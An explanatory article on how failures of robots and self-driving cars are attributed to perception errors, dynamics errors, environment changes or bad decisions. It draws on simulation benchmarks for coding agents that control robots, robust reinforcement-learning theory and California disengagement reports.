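# Perception errors, dynamics errors and environment changes in real-world robot and autonomous-vehicle failures

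## What are perception failures, dynamics failures and environment changes?

Robots and self-driving vehicles can fail because they misread their surroundings, because their own bodies or the people and vehicles around them respond to an action in a way the designers did not expect, or because they meet conditions they were not built or trained for. They can also make bad decisions with good information. Engineers, crash investigators and machine-learning researchers all sort failures into roughly these categories, though they define the boundaries differently. The categories matter because they need different remedies. For example, a better camera would not help a car that detected every obstacle and then slid on ice.

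Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stopped bus and hits it. The damage could look the same for any of four causes. The car's software may never have detected the bus. The car may have detected the bus and braked, but the road was slippery. The bus may have reversed. Or the car may have located the bus and predicted its own braking correctly, but its planner misjudged the gap beside the bus and steered into it.

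### The loop and its mathematical form

A robot or autonomous vehicle runs a loop many times a second. Software uses sensor readings to estimate the present state, such as where a bus is and how fast the car is moving. A decision rule then picks an action, the brakes and steering carry it out, and the sensors measure the world again. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) similarly describes the usual modular driving software as having separate parts for perception, localization, planning and control. End-to-end systems replace some or all of those parts with one learned mapping from observations to driving commands, so there may be no separate estimate of the bus's position for an analyst to inspect.

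Each action affects what the robot or vehicle senses next, so one error can lead to others. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, cites a result that when a policy learns by copying an expert, a small chance of error at each step can make it perform worse than the expert by an amount that grows with the square of the number of steps. By the time of a crash, the estimate, the plan and the motion may all be wrong, so the categories below are based on where the failure began.

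The standard mathematical description of the loop is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define it with these parts:

- The state s holds everything relevant about the robot and its surroundings.
- The transition dynamics T give the next state, or the probabilities of possible next states, from the present state and the action a.
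- The observation model O gives the observation z that the sensors return when the true state is s.
- The reward scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.
- The policy π turns the machine's belief, a probability distribution over possible states, into an action.

"Partially observable" means that the machine never has s itself, only z. It keeps its belief up to date by combining the two models. In the textbook version, the new belief b′ in a state s′ is

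b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum on the right uses T to predict the current state from the old belief, and the factor O then corrects that prediction using the new sensor reading. A wrong T can therefore make the estimate of the current state wrong, especially when the sensors provide little information to correct it.

A sensing error is a mismatch in O, meaning that the system's reports relate to the true state differently than its design or training assumed. A perception failure starts with the resulting wrong or missing estimate, as with the undetected bus. Aljalbout and colleagues limit O to the sensor, but here it also includes the perception software, because the policy receives only the software's output. A dynamics error is a mismatch in T. On a slippery road, for example, the car travels further under the same brake pressure than on a dry road. An environment change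 is a shift in the states, objects or tasks that the machine encounters, such as a type of bus absent from its training images.

There are two kinds of perception failure, and they need different repairs. If the software overlooks a bus in plain view, the repair is better software. A car with only cameras that misses a bus in thick fog may need another sensor. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper on adapting trained models to a given robot or vehicle, includes a proof that no amount of retraining can bring the risk of a policy using a degraded sensor channel below that of the best policy using the original channel.

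### The reality gap and the performance gap

A mismatch needs two things to compare. For a machine that learned in a simulator, these are the simulator and the world, and the research on transfer from one to the other has produced the sharpest definitions. Write T′ and O′ for the simulator's models and T and O for the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues then define

dynamics gap = average over real states and actions of D( T′(· | s, a), T(· | s, a) )

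perception gap = average over real states of D( O′(· | s), O(· | s) )

where D is some measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Other authors call the perception gap the observation gap. Together the two make up most of what the survey calls the reality gap.

The averages cover the states that occur in reality, so an environment change can widen a gap even when the simulator and the machine stay the same. Suppose a simulator reproduces braking well on dry asphalt but badly on ice. The dynamics gap is close to zero in a dry summer and large in January, when the average includes icy roads. Environment changes often cause failures this way, by moving the machine into a region where its O or T was already wrong. The slippery road can therefore have two labels, because the ice is an environment change for a car developed in a desert city, and the long slide that follows is a dynamics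 failure.

*Physical AI* treats such shifts as a separate gap, a "distribution gap", whose typical symptom is that failures concentrate on unseen objects, layouts or starting states. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* adds the condition that the sensors and the control loop stay the same. It also separates unfamiliar appearance from unfamiliar behaviour, as when a model trained in one city is used in another where people drive differently. Such behaviour belongs to T, so the categories overlap here too.

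The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments, while the performance gap is the difference in how well one policy performs in them. If J′(π) is the policy's expected discounted reward in simulation and J(π) is the same quantity in reality, the performance gap is |J′(π) − J(π)|. A simulator that paints a bus the wrong shade of red has a reality gap, but if the policy brakes for either shade, the performance gap is zero. Aljalbout and colleagues note that transfer can succeed without an exact simulator as long as the policy tolerates the differences. The performance gap can also be zero when a policy fails equally in both environments, for example by driving into the bus in simulation and again on the road.

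A measured discrepancy is poor evidence of a cause until someone links it to failures, and much of the research has not done this. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies of the reality gap in tests of automated driving. Only 61 reported metrics from more than one family (sensor correspondence, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, safety outcomes), and they caution that even this coverage does not establish which discrepancies change a test's pass-or-fail result.

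Researchers also disagree about how many gaps there are. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, lists two, in observation and interaction. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) lists four, in observation, action, transition and reward. Aljalbout and colleagues define two main gaps, then add actuation (motors that lag or have dead zones) and system design (lost data packets, safety stops that the simulator lacks). Most actuation errors fit reasonably well under T, where *Physical AI* puts them, because a motor that delivers less torque than the policy commanded changes the next state.

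### Bad decisions and broken parts

Dividing failures into perception and dynamics leaves out two other causes. One is the decision failure, in which the system chooses a wrong plan or action even though its state estimate and its model of the response were adequate. The planner that misjudges the gap beside the bus is one example. Another is a policy that learned the wrong goal. *Physical AI* describes a simulator that rewards a robot for pushing a part in to the right depth, even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Research on the reality gap is poorly suited to finding decision failures. For instance, Lambertenghi and colleagues classify components as simulated or real but leave out planning, because it belongs to the system under test.

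The three categories also leave out hardware and software faults. Safety engineers distinguish a fault, where a part breaks or a program malfunctions, from a functional insufficiency, where every part works as built but the specification or performance falls short. If a car hits a bus it failed to detect because a camera cable came loose, a better bus detector would not have prevented the crash.

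Delay is hard to classify. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about four metres in 0.3 seconds, so a detection that arrives that late places the bus about four metres farther away than it is. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* treats latency as a separate class. *Physical AI* mentions timing under observation and actuator delay under dynamics. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, groups "sensor input delay" with hardware and software issues.

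That study's scheme sorts causes by the function that went wrong, which makes it easy to connect to the road data. The first two columns below follow Khan and colleagues, and the other two apply the terms defined above.

| Module | Its task | Failure in front of the bus | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Determine the car's location | The car places itself half a lane to the left | Perception failure |
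| Perception | Perceive relevant objects nearby | The software misses the bus | Perception failure |
| Prediction | Predict what those objects will do | The software expects the bus to stay put, and it reverses | Dynamics failure, in the behaviour of others |
| Planning | Create a collision-free, lawful plan | The planner picks a gap that is too narrow | Decision failure |
| Control | Execute the plan correctly | The controller brakes as if for a dry road | Dynamics failure |
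| System | Determine when performance falls short | A computer crashes and no monitor reacts | Hardware or software fault |

The study has no separate category for environment change, which appears in several places in its list of 38 detailed causes. The study counts a discrepancy between map and road under localization, and a problem with the operational design domain (the conditions the system was designed for) under control. It puts construction zones and unexpected road conditions in a seventh category, for factors outside the driving system. A count by module will therefore tend to hide environment changes. Khan and colleagues warn that their categories mostly describe functional insufficiencies, not root causes.

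### When another road user does the unexpected

The reversing bus is hard to classify. The next state includes the position of the bus, so whatever moves the bus is part of T, and a wrong forecast of its position is an error about T. Aljalbout and colleagues partly agree, listing human behaviour among the sources of the dynamics gap, next to friction and battery voltage. Yet nothing was wrong with the car's physics model. The car lacked a model of a bus driver, and a perfect model of tyres and brakes would not have improved the forecast. Lambertenghi and colleagues use one component for "actors" and another for actuation and vehicle dynamics. That seems the better practice, since a total for "dynamics failures" can change a great deal depending on whether it includes prediction errors.

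By convention, the state s holds physical facts such as positions, speeds and signals, while intentions and the grip of the road belong to T. The driver's intention to reverse is arguably also a fact about the present. Mathematically, it could be included in s, as could road friction, and the same crash would then be a failure to estimate s, which is a perception failure. Under the convention used here, the crash is a perception failure if the bus had its reversing lights on and the software missed them.

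A crash in San Francisco on 23 March 2023 shows how hard it can be to separate perception failures from prediction failures. A car operated by Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated city bus. According to the company's recall filing, quoted by InsideEVs, the software at first perceived both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one. When the bus slowed, the software still predicted that it would move forward, based on how it expected the hidden front section to behave, and the car braked too late. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, the US road-safety regulator's form for the recall, describes the risk that the software could "inaccurately predict the movement of articulated vehicles". In the belief formula, the software kept projecting the bus's motion through T without a reading of the front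 section to correct it. It is fair to call this a prediction failure, but an analyst who started from the blocked view could defend calling it a perception failure, so the label depends on the rule of attribution.

### The norm-bounded observation adversary

Much of the theory of robust learned policies deals with errors in what the policy observes, and it models them in one particular way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, imagine an adversary who stands between the world and the policy. At each step t the true observation is oₜ and the adversary substitutes a report ôₜ, subject to

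‖ôₜ − oₜ‖ ≤ ε at every step.

The policy chooses an action from the reported observation, but the unchanged T determines the next state from the true state and that action. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring distance. Zhang and colleagues use the maximum norm in their experiments, which limits the largest change to any single number in the observation. For video games with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, they set ε to 1/255, which allows a change of one brightness step in every pixel. If the observation is instead the distance to the bus in metres and ε is 0.5, the adversary may report the bus as half a metre farther away than it is at every step of the approach. The choice of ε does not show how large real errors are.

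The adversary stands for the worst measurement error within the bound and need not be a malicious person. In the paper's example, a car plans from a slightly wrong GPS position and hits a wall. This model differs from the POMDP because O fixes the probability of each reading, whereas the adversary picks the permitted reading that hurts this particular policy most. The robust Markov decision process, from a different tradition, leaves observations unchanged and takes the worst case over T, for example over a robot's mass. Both approaches are called robust reinforcement learning, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) includes a warning against confusing them. The benchmark in *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also separates disruptions of the observed state from disruptions of the environment.

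A certificate is a proof about what this adversary can achieve. Some certificates cover single actions. For example, Zhang and colleagues report an "action certification rate", the share of actions in a run that no perturbation within ε could have changed. Such a certificate guarantees that the action stays the same, but not that it is correct. If the policy fails to brake for the bus on a clean image and that action is certified, it will also fail to brake on every version of the image perturbed within ε.

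Zhang and colleagues prove that an adversary can reduce a policy's expected reward by at most a constant α times the largest shift it can cause in the policy's action probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a common setting, α is nearly 20,000 times the largest single-step reward, but the total reward can never vary by more than 200 times that amount. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities shift by less than about 0.01.

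Other certificates give a lower bound on the expected total reward under any permitted adversary. A common method is policy smoothing, used in *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which adds random noise to each observation before the policy acts. Two nearby observations then have largely overlapping noisy versions, so the adversary can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount. To calculate the bound, researchers run the noisy policy many times, record how often the total reward exceeds each threshold, subtract the most that the adversary could have changed, and add up what remains. The bound does not apply to the original policy without noise.

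The meaning of ε varies between papers. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026), ε limits the norm of the perturbations from all steps of a run combined. With the Euclidean norm and a run of 100 steps, an adversary who perturbs every step equally can perturb each one by at most ε/10. A lower bound proved for a given ε under this definition is therefore a much weaker guarantee than the same bound proved with perturbations of up to ε allowed at every step.

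## How can a failure be assigned to a cause?

Suppose a self-driving car scrapes the rear corner of a parked bus while passing it. Its software placed the corner 30 centimetres farther from the car's path than it really was, and its planner left 20 centimetres of clearance. An analyst could simply record a collision. She could record the first error that made the manoeuvre fail, which was the misjudged corner. She could also list the planner's small clearance as a second cause, because half a metre would have been enough to get past. Or she could rebuild the scene in a simulator, give the planner the true outline of the bus and see whether the car still scrapes it. Experts who classify the logs of test vehicles face the same choice, but they usually can't rerun the scene.

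Simulated robots are good for comparing these methods because the simulator stores the true position of everything and can rerun the same scene. Three benchmarks from 2026 used more than one method. All three test coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs to control a robot. Their percentages can't be assumed to hold for cars, but assigning a failure to a cause is difficult for much the same reasons.

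### Labelling a failure from its record

The simplest way to label a failure is by its visible symptom. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight coding agents on hard tasks with simulated robots, from packing a lunch box to catching a ball, and analysed 4,772 failures. A hand, tool or object missed its required position in 19% of them, the robot never made the contact it needed in 17%, and it lost its balance or gait in 16%. Dropped objects and collisions each accounted for about 10%. Anyone can check these labels against the video, but they don't identify the cause. A robot may drop a carton because it misjudged the carton's position, chose a bad place to grip it, or gripped it too weakly.

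*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on textbook physics and chemistry experiments with a simulated robot arm. It assigns each failed run one cause, the first decisive error rather than the last visible symptom. To find this error, the analyst discards every error that the agent later corrected, then picks the earliest remaining one after which the run could no longer succeed. If two causes are present, the analyst picks the earlier one that would have been enough on its own to cause the failure.

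Under this rule, errors in acting on the apparatus account for 62% to 80% of each agent's failed runs. Errors in observing, such as misreading a digit, account for 8% to 23%, and errors in working out the result account for at most 25%.

Deciding when a task "could no longer succeed" requires a judgment about what would have happened, so the rule is less objective than it sounds. In the bus example, if the planner always leaves 20 centimetres, the scrape is certain from the moment of the misjudgment. If the planner chooses its margin case by case, it could still have avoided the scrape, and the decisive error is arguably the planner's. The assignment also depends on what the analyst can see. Gao and colleagues count missed keys and slipping grasps as contact errors, under acting, though a missed key can begin with a wrong estimate of where the key is. Some cases also need a convention, such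 as counting the cause as acting when an agent obtained an accurate result and failed only to put the bench back in order.

The bus example seems to need two causes, and *Embodied First Exam* allows up to two root causes per failure. The labeller must support each one with a moment in the video or an entry in the log. The labeller may leave the cause blank if the evidence is too thin, or name a broad category without a subtype. A time limit never counts as a cause, so the labeller must name what was going wrong when time ran out.

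The results show how hard it is to assign a failure to a cause. Control problems appear in 68% of the 4,772 failures, and cognition problems, which include perception and planning, appear in 12%. Another 2% involve mistakes in recording or submitting the answer, and 21% have no labelled root cause. These shares add up to 103%, so at most about 3% of failures have causes from two different categories. The labellers could blame both the estimate and the motion for a failure, but they rarely did. In 47% of failures, they gave no cause more specific than "control".

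Perception was labeled a root cause in just 4% of the failures in which the agents had only sensor readings. Wang and colleagues put little weight on that number because the labels come from replay videos and logs, without the simulator's true state, and a wrong estimate and a wrong motion often look the same there. They therefore base most of their analysis on the stage of the task at which an attempt failed. That seems sensible, because different agents tend to fail a given task at the same stage (61% of pairs of failures shared a stage, compared with 37% expected by chance). But when two agents failed at the same stage, their labels shared a symptom in only 40% of pairs.

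To identify an environment change under any labelling rule, the analyst needs to know which conditions the system was built or trained for, as well as what the record of the run shows. *Embodied First Exam* has a category for faults in the task or environment, meaning that no legal solution existed or that something happened that the agent could not react to. None of the 4,772 failures fell into this category, but it is much narrower than environment change as defined here.

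### Replacing an estimate with the truth

Oracle substitution tests a suspected cause of failure by removing it. The experimenter replaces one of the system's estimates with the true value, or has one of its tasks performed perfectly, and leaves everything else unchanged. The experimenter then reruns the same cases and counts how many failures disappear.

Reruns that supply correct information need to be compared with reruns that supply nothing, because some failures disappear on any second attempt. In *Embodied First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had 91 failures at stages that need precision, such as fitting parts together. It solved 21% of them when given the exact position, orientation and size of every object, and 19% in a comparison run whose only change was to hide the signal that indicates success. The same information helped more at stages that need less precision, such as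 putting something in a container, where the model solved 34% of 97 failures with it and 14% in the comparison run.

Gao and colleagues replaced whole parts of the job in five of their experiments. One change gave the agent a written method with all the formulas. Another gave it tools that carried out every physical operation without fail, so the agent only had to name the part and the place. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

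| Supplied to the agent | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Written method | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Every operation carried out | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Both | 80 | 70 | 40 |

Here, substitution and the first-decisive-error labels both indicate that the agents fail mainly at acting. The samples are small, though. Every success rate for a single experiment is 0, 50 or 100%, which suggests two runs per experiment and ten per cell, so a ten-point difference would amount to one run.

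It is less clear which aspect of acting causes the failures. With the tools, an agent only has to name a part, not locate it precisely enough to grip it, so they remove some perception errors as well as slips and collisions. Gao and colleagues also supplied true depth measurements and collision-free motion planning, and success changed by at most 10 points. They conclude that contact, rather than 3D perception or motion planning, is the limit. But the depth measurements covered only the visible surfaces. The agent still had to work out each object's position and hidden shape, so the experiment does not rule out errors in those estimates.

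A substitution is supposed to remove one error and leave the rest of the system alone, but an agent that receives new information may change its whole approach. In the last row of the table, all three agents did worse when they received the written method as well as the tools. Gao and colleagues found that the agents followed its steps without adapting to the state of the bench. For example, they read a pointer before the tray had come to rest. Similarly, in *Embodied First Exam*, agents working from sensors mostly sent one short movement at a time and looked again, whereas agents with full access to the simulator mostly wrote a program to compute the motion.

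Oracle substitution also needs somewhere to put the truth, such as a list of detected objects, and an end-to-end policy may have none.

### Why labels and substitution disagree in RoboARC

The sharpest disagreement comes from *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 90 simulated puzzles in which a robot has to separate hooked pieces, thread a rope or guide a part through a gap barely wider than the part. In one setting, the agent works from camera images with depth and the robot's joint readings, and gets a single attempt. In the other, it can read the simulator's full state and reset the scene any number of times. GPT-6 Astra solved 43% of the puzzles in the first setting and 86% in the second.

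The team divided each run into attempts at successive steps and assigned one cause to every failed attempt. "Perception" means the agent misjudged an object's position, orientation or size. "Planning" means the robot followed the program's commands, but they could not have achieved the goal. "Execution" means the commands would have achieved the goal, but the robot or the object did not move as intended. In the sensor-only regime, execution accounts for 38% of failed attempts, planning for 25% and perception for 5%. The rest were program errors or unclear.

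For the substitution, the team had GPT-6 Astra work from its sensors again on 15 puzzles with rigid parts, three times per puzzle. Some runs also received the true pose (position and orientation) of every part, some the true geometry of the parts, and some both. The team repeated all of this with unlimited resets.

| Supplied to the agent | Solved, single attempt | Solved, unlimited resets |
|---|---|---|
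| Nothing | 11 of 45 (24.4%) | 19 of 45 (42.2%) |
| Object poses | 13 of 45 (28.9%) | 23 of 45 (51.1%) |
| Part geometry | 17 of 45 (37.8%) | 23 of 45 (51.1%) |
| Both | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 33 of 45 (73.3%) |

In the single-attempt runs, supplying accurate part poses raised the success rate by 4.4 percentage points, supplying accurate geometry raised it by 13.3, and supplying both raised it by 35.6. Supplying both reduced the number of failures from 34 to 18, or by 47%, whereas only 5% of failures had been labeled as perception errors.

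Most of this contradiction probably comes from the labelling rule. Wang and colleagues state that their label describes what happens in the attempt, so an error in judging a part's shape is labelled by the failure it leads to. If the agent computes a path around the wrong shape and the part hits something some minutes later, that counts as a planning failure. If the agent closes the gripper in the wrong place and the part slips, that counts as an execution failure.

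In one case study, GPT-6 Astra had to separate two interlocked claws. It built a model of them from the camera images, began moving after seven minutes, and stopped on contact four times in the next hour and a half. It then noted in its log that a fuller reconstruction had revealed a section of the bend missing from the earlier model. The claws were still hooked when time ran out. Classified by symptom, those stops would be labeled "collision", and only the log connects them to an error in the modeled shape. In another run on the same puzzle, the agent spent half an hour on its geometric model before it moved, and it succeeded.

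The agents' own measurements partly fit this account. An agent's best estimate of a part's position in a run was typically within 1.5 millimetres, while its best estimate of a part's extent was typically off by 13.9 millimetres on the worst side. Supplying the true shape showed that shape errors matter, but comparing error sizes would have suggested that they hardly do, because the errors were about as large in successful runs as in failed ones. This comparison covers only the runs in which an agent stated a usable estimate, and an error on a side that the part never has to clear does no harm.

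The 47% should not replace the 5% as the share of perception failures in RoboARC. The labels cover seven agents and all kinds of puzzle, and they count attempts, so an agent that repeats the same slip thirty times adds thirty execution failures. The substitution covers only one agent and counts whole runs. Its 15 puzzles were also limited to ones that GPT-6 Astra had already solved with full access but failed from its sensors. This selection excluded puzzles that were too hard for the agent even with perfect information, so missing information was bound to matter more in this group than across the benchmark.

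Substitution can also overstate how much perception contributed to a failure. An agent with a clumsy grip may succeed once it knows the exact geometry, because it can choose a path with more clearance. The true geometry then prevents the failure without improving the grip. The experiment also never supplied masses or friction, so it cannot show how many failures a better model of the transition dynamics would have prevented.

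*Embodied First Exam* has the same mismatch on a broader set of tasks. Perception errors appear in 4% of its sensor-only failures, yet giving GPT-6 Astra the exact object state raised its success rate from 28% to 45% on 391 tasks. This is not independent confirmation, because the two benchmarks share several authors and RoboARC is one of the task suites in *Embodied First Exam*.

### Dividing the credit when causes interact

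Giving the agent both poses and geometry produced a gain of 35.6 points, twice the 17.8-point total from giving it each separately. This is because the exact shape of a claw is of limited use to an agent that does not know exactly where the claw is, and the reverse is also true.

A common way to divide such a joint gain is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. It takes every order in which one could supply the items, notes how much each item adds at its turn, and averages. With two items there are two orders. Using the single-attempt counts from the table:

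poses = ½ · [(13 − 11) + (27 − 17)] / 45 = 13.3 points

geometry = ½ · [(17 − 11) + (27 − 13)] / 45 = 22.2 points

The method is attractive because the two shares add up to the full 35.6 points, but neither share predicts the result of a single repair. Fixing only the pose estimates should gain 4.4 points, while fixing them after the geometry should gain 22.2. The pose share of 13.3 is the average of those two gains. It is not the percentage of failures that pose errors caused, because many of these failures have no single cause.

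The split between poses and geometry also depends on how resets are treated. With unlimited resets, poses and geometry each added 8.9 points alone and 31.1 together, so each has a Shapley share of 15.6 points. If resets count as a third item, the total gain of 48.9 points divides into 14.1 for poses, 18.5 for geometry and 16.3 for resets. Geometry's lead over poses in the original split is based on 17 solved runs against 13. The interaction is also uncertain, since Wang and colleagues give it a standard error of 9 points, about half its size.

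The split is more useful where causes hardly interact. In *Embodied First Exam*, exact object state added 17 points, unlimited resets added 25, and the two together added 40, close to the sum of 42. The Shapley shares, 16 and 24, are therefore almost the same as the separate effects. However, resets do not correspond to any one cause of failure, because they let an agent retry after a bad estimate, a bad plan or a slip.

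Causes can also interact in the opposite way, so that fixing either one would have prevented the failure. Suppose low sun dazzles the camera of a self-driving car. The vision software overestimates the distance to the bus ahead and reports that the estimate is highly uncertain. The planner uses the estimate without accounting for the uncertainty, so the car brakes too late and hits the bus. Either better vision in glare or a planner that slows down when distance estimates are uncertain would have prevented the crash. An engineer who tests the vision software alone may find it acceptable because it reported the uncertainty, and one who tests the planner alone with accurate distances will find nothing wrong. The fault lies in how the two modules work together, so a scheme that assigns each failure to one module has no category for it.

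The Shapley value gives each module half the credit in the glare example, where either repair alone prevents the crash. It gives the same shares when a crash is prevented only by making both repairs. An engineer therefore can't tell from the shares whether one repair is enough, so it is better to publish the success rate for every combination of repairs, as Wang and colleagues do, than a single set of shares.

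### Do two labellers agree?

If labels measured a fact about a failure, two careful labelling methods should usually agree. Wang and colleagues checked this by labelling RoboARC failures in two ways, first by reading the agent's transcript and then by replaying the robot's movements in the simulator and applying numerical rules. Under these rules, the cause is planning if every joint stayed within 0.05 radians of its command and the step still failed. The cause is execution if a joint was blocked or lagged behind, or if the object slipped out of a closed gripper. The cause is perception if the agent's reported position for an object was more than a centimetre from the true one.

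Execution was the most common cause of failure in both the transcript and the replay labels, followed by planning and then perception. In the sensor-only regime, the replay method attributed 55% of failed runs to execution, 36% to planning and 10% to perception. The two methods agreed much less on individual cases, assigning the same cause to the same step of the same run in 135 of 293 cases (46%). In 85 of the 158 disagreements, the transcript label was execution and the replay label was planning.

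Chance would produce much of that 46% agreement. Two labellers who picked causes at random in the overall proportions would agree in about 45% of cases if both could choose only from the three physical causes, or about 30% if the transcript reader could also answer "unclear" or "program error". These estimates are rough because the mix of causes in the 293 cases may differ from the overall mix. Still, a ranking of causes can look stable across methods even when the labels on individual failures are close to unreliable.

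The replay rule can also miss perception failures, which matters for the main finding. It checks the reported position of an object but not its shape, and it tolerates errors of up to a centimetre in puzzles where the clearance can be 3 millimetres. A run that failed because of a misjudged shape could therefore never count as a perception failure.

*Embodied First Exam* gives less evidence on whether its labelers agree. One language model wrote most of the labels, and a second wrote the rest and reviewed every file. The two models left the root cause blank at different rates, so Wang and colleagues advise against using the root-cause shares to compare agents. The model that wrote most of the labels is also from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, one of the agents tested.

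### Tests on real hardware

The true state is not available on a physical robot. If the robot's policy was trained in a simulator, two bench tests can at least distinguish dynamics mismatches between the simulator and the robot from observation mismatches.

To test for a dynamics error, an engineer records a sequence of motor commands, sends it to the simulated robot and the real one from the same starting position, and compares the two motions. The engineer switches the policy off, so a camera error cannot affect the motion. If the simulated arm swings through 30 degrees and the real arm through 27, the difference lies in the transition dynamics. The engineer should run the sequence on the real robot several times, because small differences at the start can grow once the robot touches something. In RoboARC's simulator, all 3,618 replays ended in exactly the recorded state, but a real arm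 will vary from one run to the next. Only a difference larger than that variation is evidence of a mismatch.

To test whether the simulator's sensor readings match the real ones, the engineer places the robot and the objects at measured positions, sets the simulator to the same positions and compares the images, depth maps and joint readings. Nothing moves, so friction and motor lag have no effect. She can then feed both sets of readings to the policy. If it issues nearly the same command for each, the difference between them is unlikely to explain a failure in that state.

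These tests can miss errors that arise only in combination, such as an image that blurs because the arm is shaking. To find out whether a measured mismatch between the simulator and reality caused the failures, an engineer can add it to the simulator and check whether the policy starts to fail there as it did in reality. This reverses oracle substitution by adding an error instead of removing one. The approach covers only part of the problem for a car, because engineers can replay a braking command on a test track but not the behavior of other drivers.

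## What do autonomous-vehicle disengagement records show?

Many published breakdowns of self-driving failures by cause use the disengagement reports that companies file with the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Since 2014, companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads have had to report each year the occasions when a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) gives a total of more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025. The disengagement reports contain a short description of each event but no sensor recordings, so analysts can't rerun the event and have to classify its cause from the description.

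### Who writes the reports

Each report gives the company, date, vehicle and road type, and states whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger ended autonomous mode. The cause is described in a free-text field, and the DMV supplies no categories for it. In a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan and colleagues examined the reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that safety drivers wrote these descriptions in response to company prompts. The prompts varied widely in detail, and some changed between the two years.

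Drivers ended autonomous mode in 86% of the cases, often as a precaution, because companies tell them to take over if they have any doubt. It's unclear whether companies had to report precautionary takeovers. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (Skokan and Mareček, 2025) quotes the regulation, which covers a driver's takeover only when safe operation requires it. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules adopted in 2026 describes the old requirement as also covering "precautionary or routine interventions."

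In practice, each company used its own definition of a disengagement. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, simulated what would have happened without each takeover and left out the cases where nothing bad would have followed. A company that counts every takeover will report more disengagements than Waymo for the same driving, and a different mix of causes.

The record also leaves out driving on private roads, driving in other states, and driving under a deployment permit, which is the permit for commercial service. A company stops reporting on driving that it moves from testing to deployment, so the record probably over-represents less mature systems. Test mileage also varies a lot from year to year. The Robot Report gives 9.1 million test miles for the year to November 2023, and SCVNews gives 4.5 million for the following year.

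Even a trend within one company is hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, points out that Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have become worse, but harder routes or more cautious drivers would also lower the figure.

### What the federal study found

Khan and colleagues sorted the 2022 and 2023 reports by the module that seemed to have fallen short. Of the reports with a known cause, 24% fell under prediction, 21% under planning, 17% under perception, 17% under system (mostly hardware and software issues), 11% under control and 9% under localization. Factors outside the driving system made up 1%. (The study's detailed counts add up to slightly different figures for two modules, 20% for planning and 12% for control.)

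This report counts localization errors as perception failures, and the perception and localization modules together account for 26% of all reports. But most of the localization reports concern mapping discrepancies, which account for 7% of all reports. If the road had changed since the company mapped it, these are environment changes, and perception failures fall to about 19%. The published counts don't separate roads that had changed from maps that were wrong from the start.

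The share of failures attributed to dynamics depends even more on the definition. If dynamics means only how the vehicle responds to commands, its share is at most the 11% classed under control. If it also includes the motion of other road users, adding the 24% classed under prediction brings the total to 35%. Perception failures are more than twice as common as dynamics failures under the first definition, but less common under the second.

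Decision failures stay at 21% in both versions. Environment change accounts for at most 8%, which comes from maps and factors outside the driving system. That figure is probably too low, because the descriptions did not clearly mention weather. If rain on a sensor made the software miss a car, the report would most likely count as a perception failure.

### How far one company's wording moves the result

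The 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 contain only 542 distinct descriptions, about 4% of the number of reports. Apple filed 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports, so its standard phrases heavily influence the totals.

The table shows how the shares change between the two years, and how they change when each distinct description is counted once rather than once for every report that uses it. The last column is recalculated from the yearly percentages that Khan and colleagues published, excluding descriptions that gave no cause or recorded a driver's mistake.

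| Category | Reports, 2022 | Reports, 2023 | Distinct descriptions, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 19% | 31% | 11% |
| Planning | 29% | 8% | 23% |
| Perception | 21% | 13% | 16% |
| System | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| Control | 7% | 17% | 21% |
| Localization | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| Outside the driving system | 2% | 1% | 11% |

Prediction is the leading cause in the federal study almost entirely because of Apple's reports. Khan and colleagues break down the causes for five companies, and their percentages imply that Apple filed about 97% of all the reports that list prediction as the cause. Prediction accounts for about 2% of the reports from all other companies.

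In *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ward (2024) grouped the 2023 disengagement descriptions by their wording and found 1,926 reports in which the stated cause was an incorrect prediction leading to an unsatisfactory motion plan. Apple filed about 1,916 prediction reports that year, so these are almost certainly the same events. The description involves both the prediction and planning modules. Khan and colleagues evidently counted these reports under prediction, which makes sense if the first error is the cause. If they had counted them under planning, planning would have had 38% of the 2023 reports instead of 8%, and prediction about 1%.

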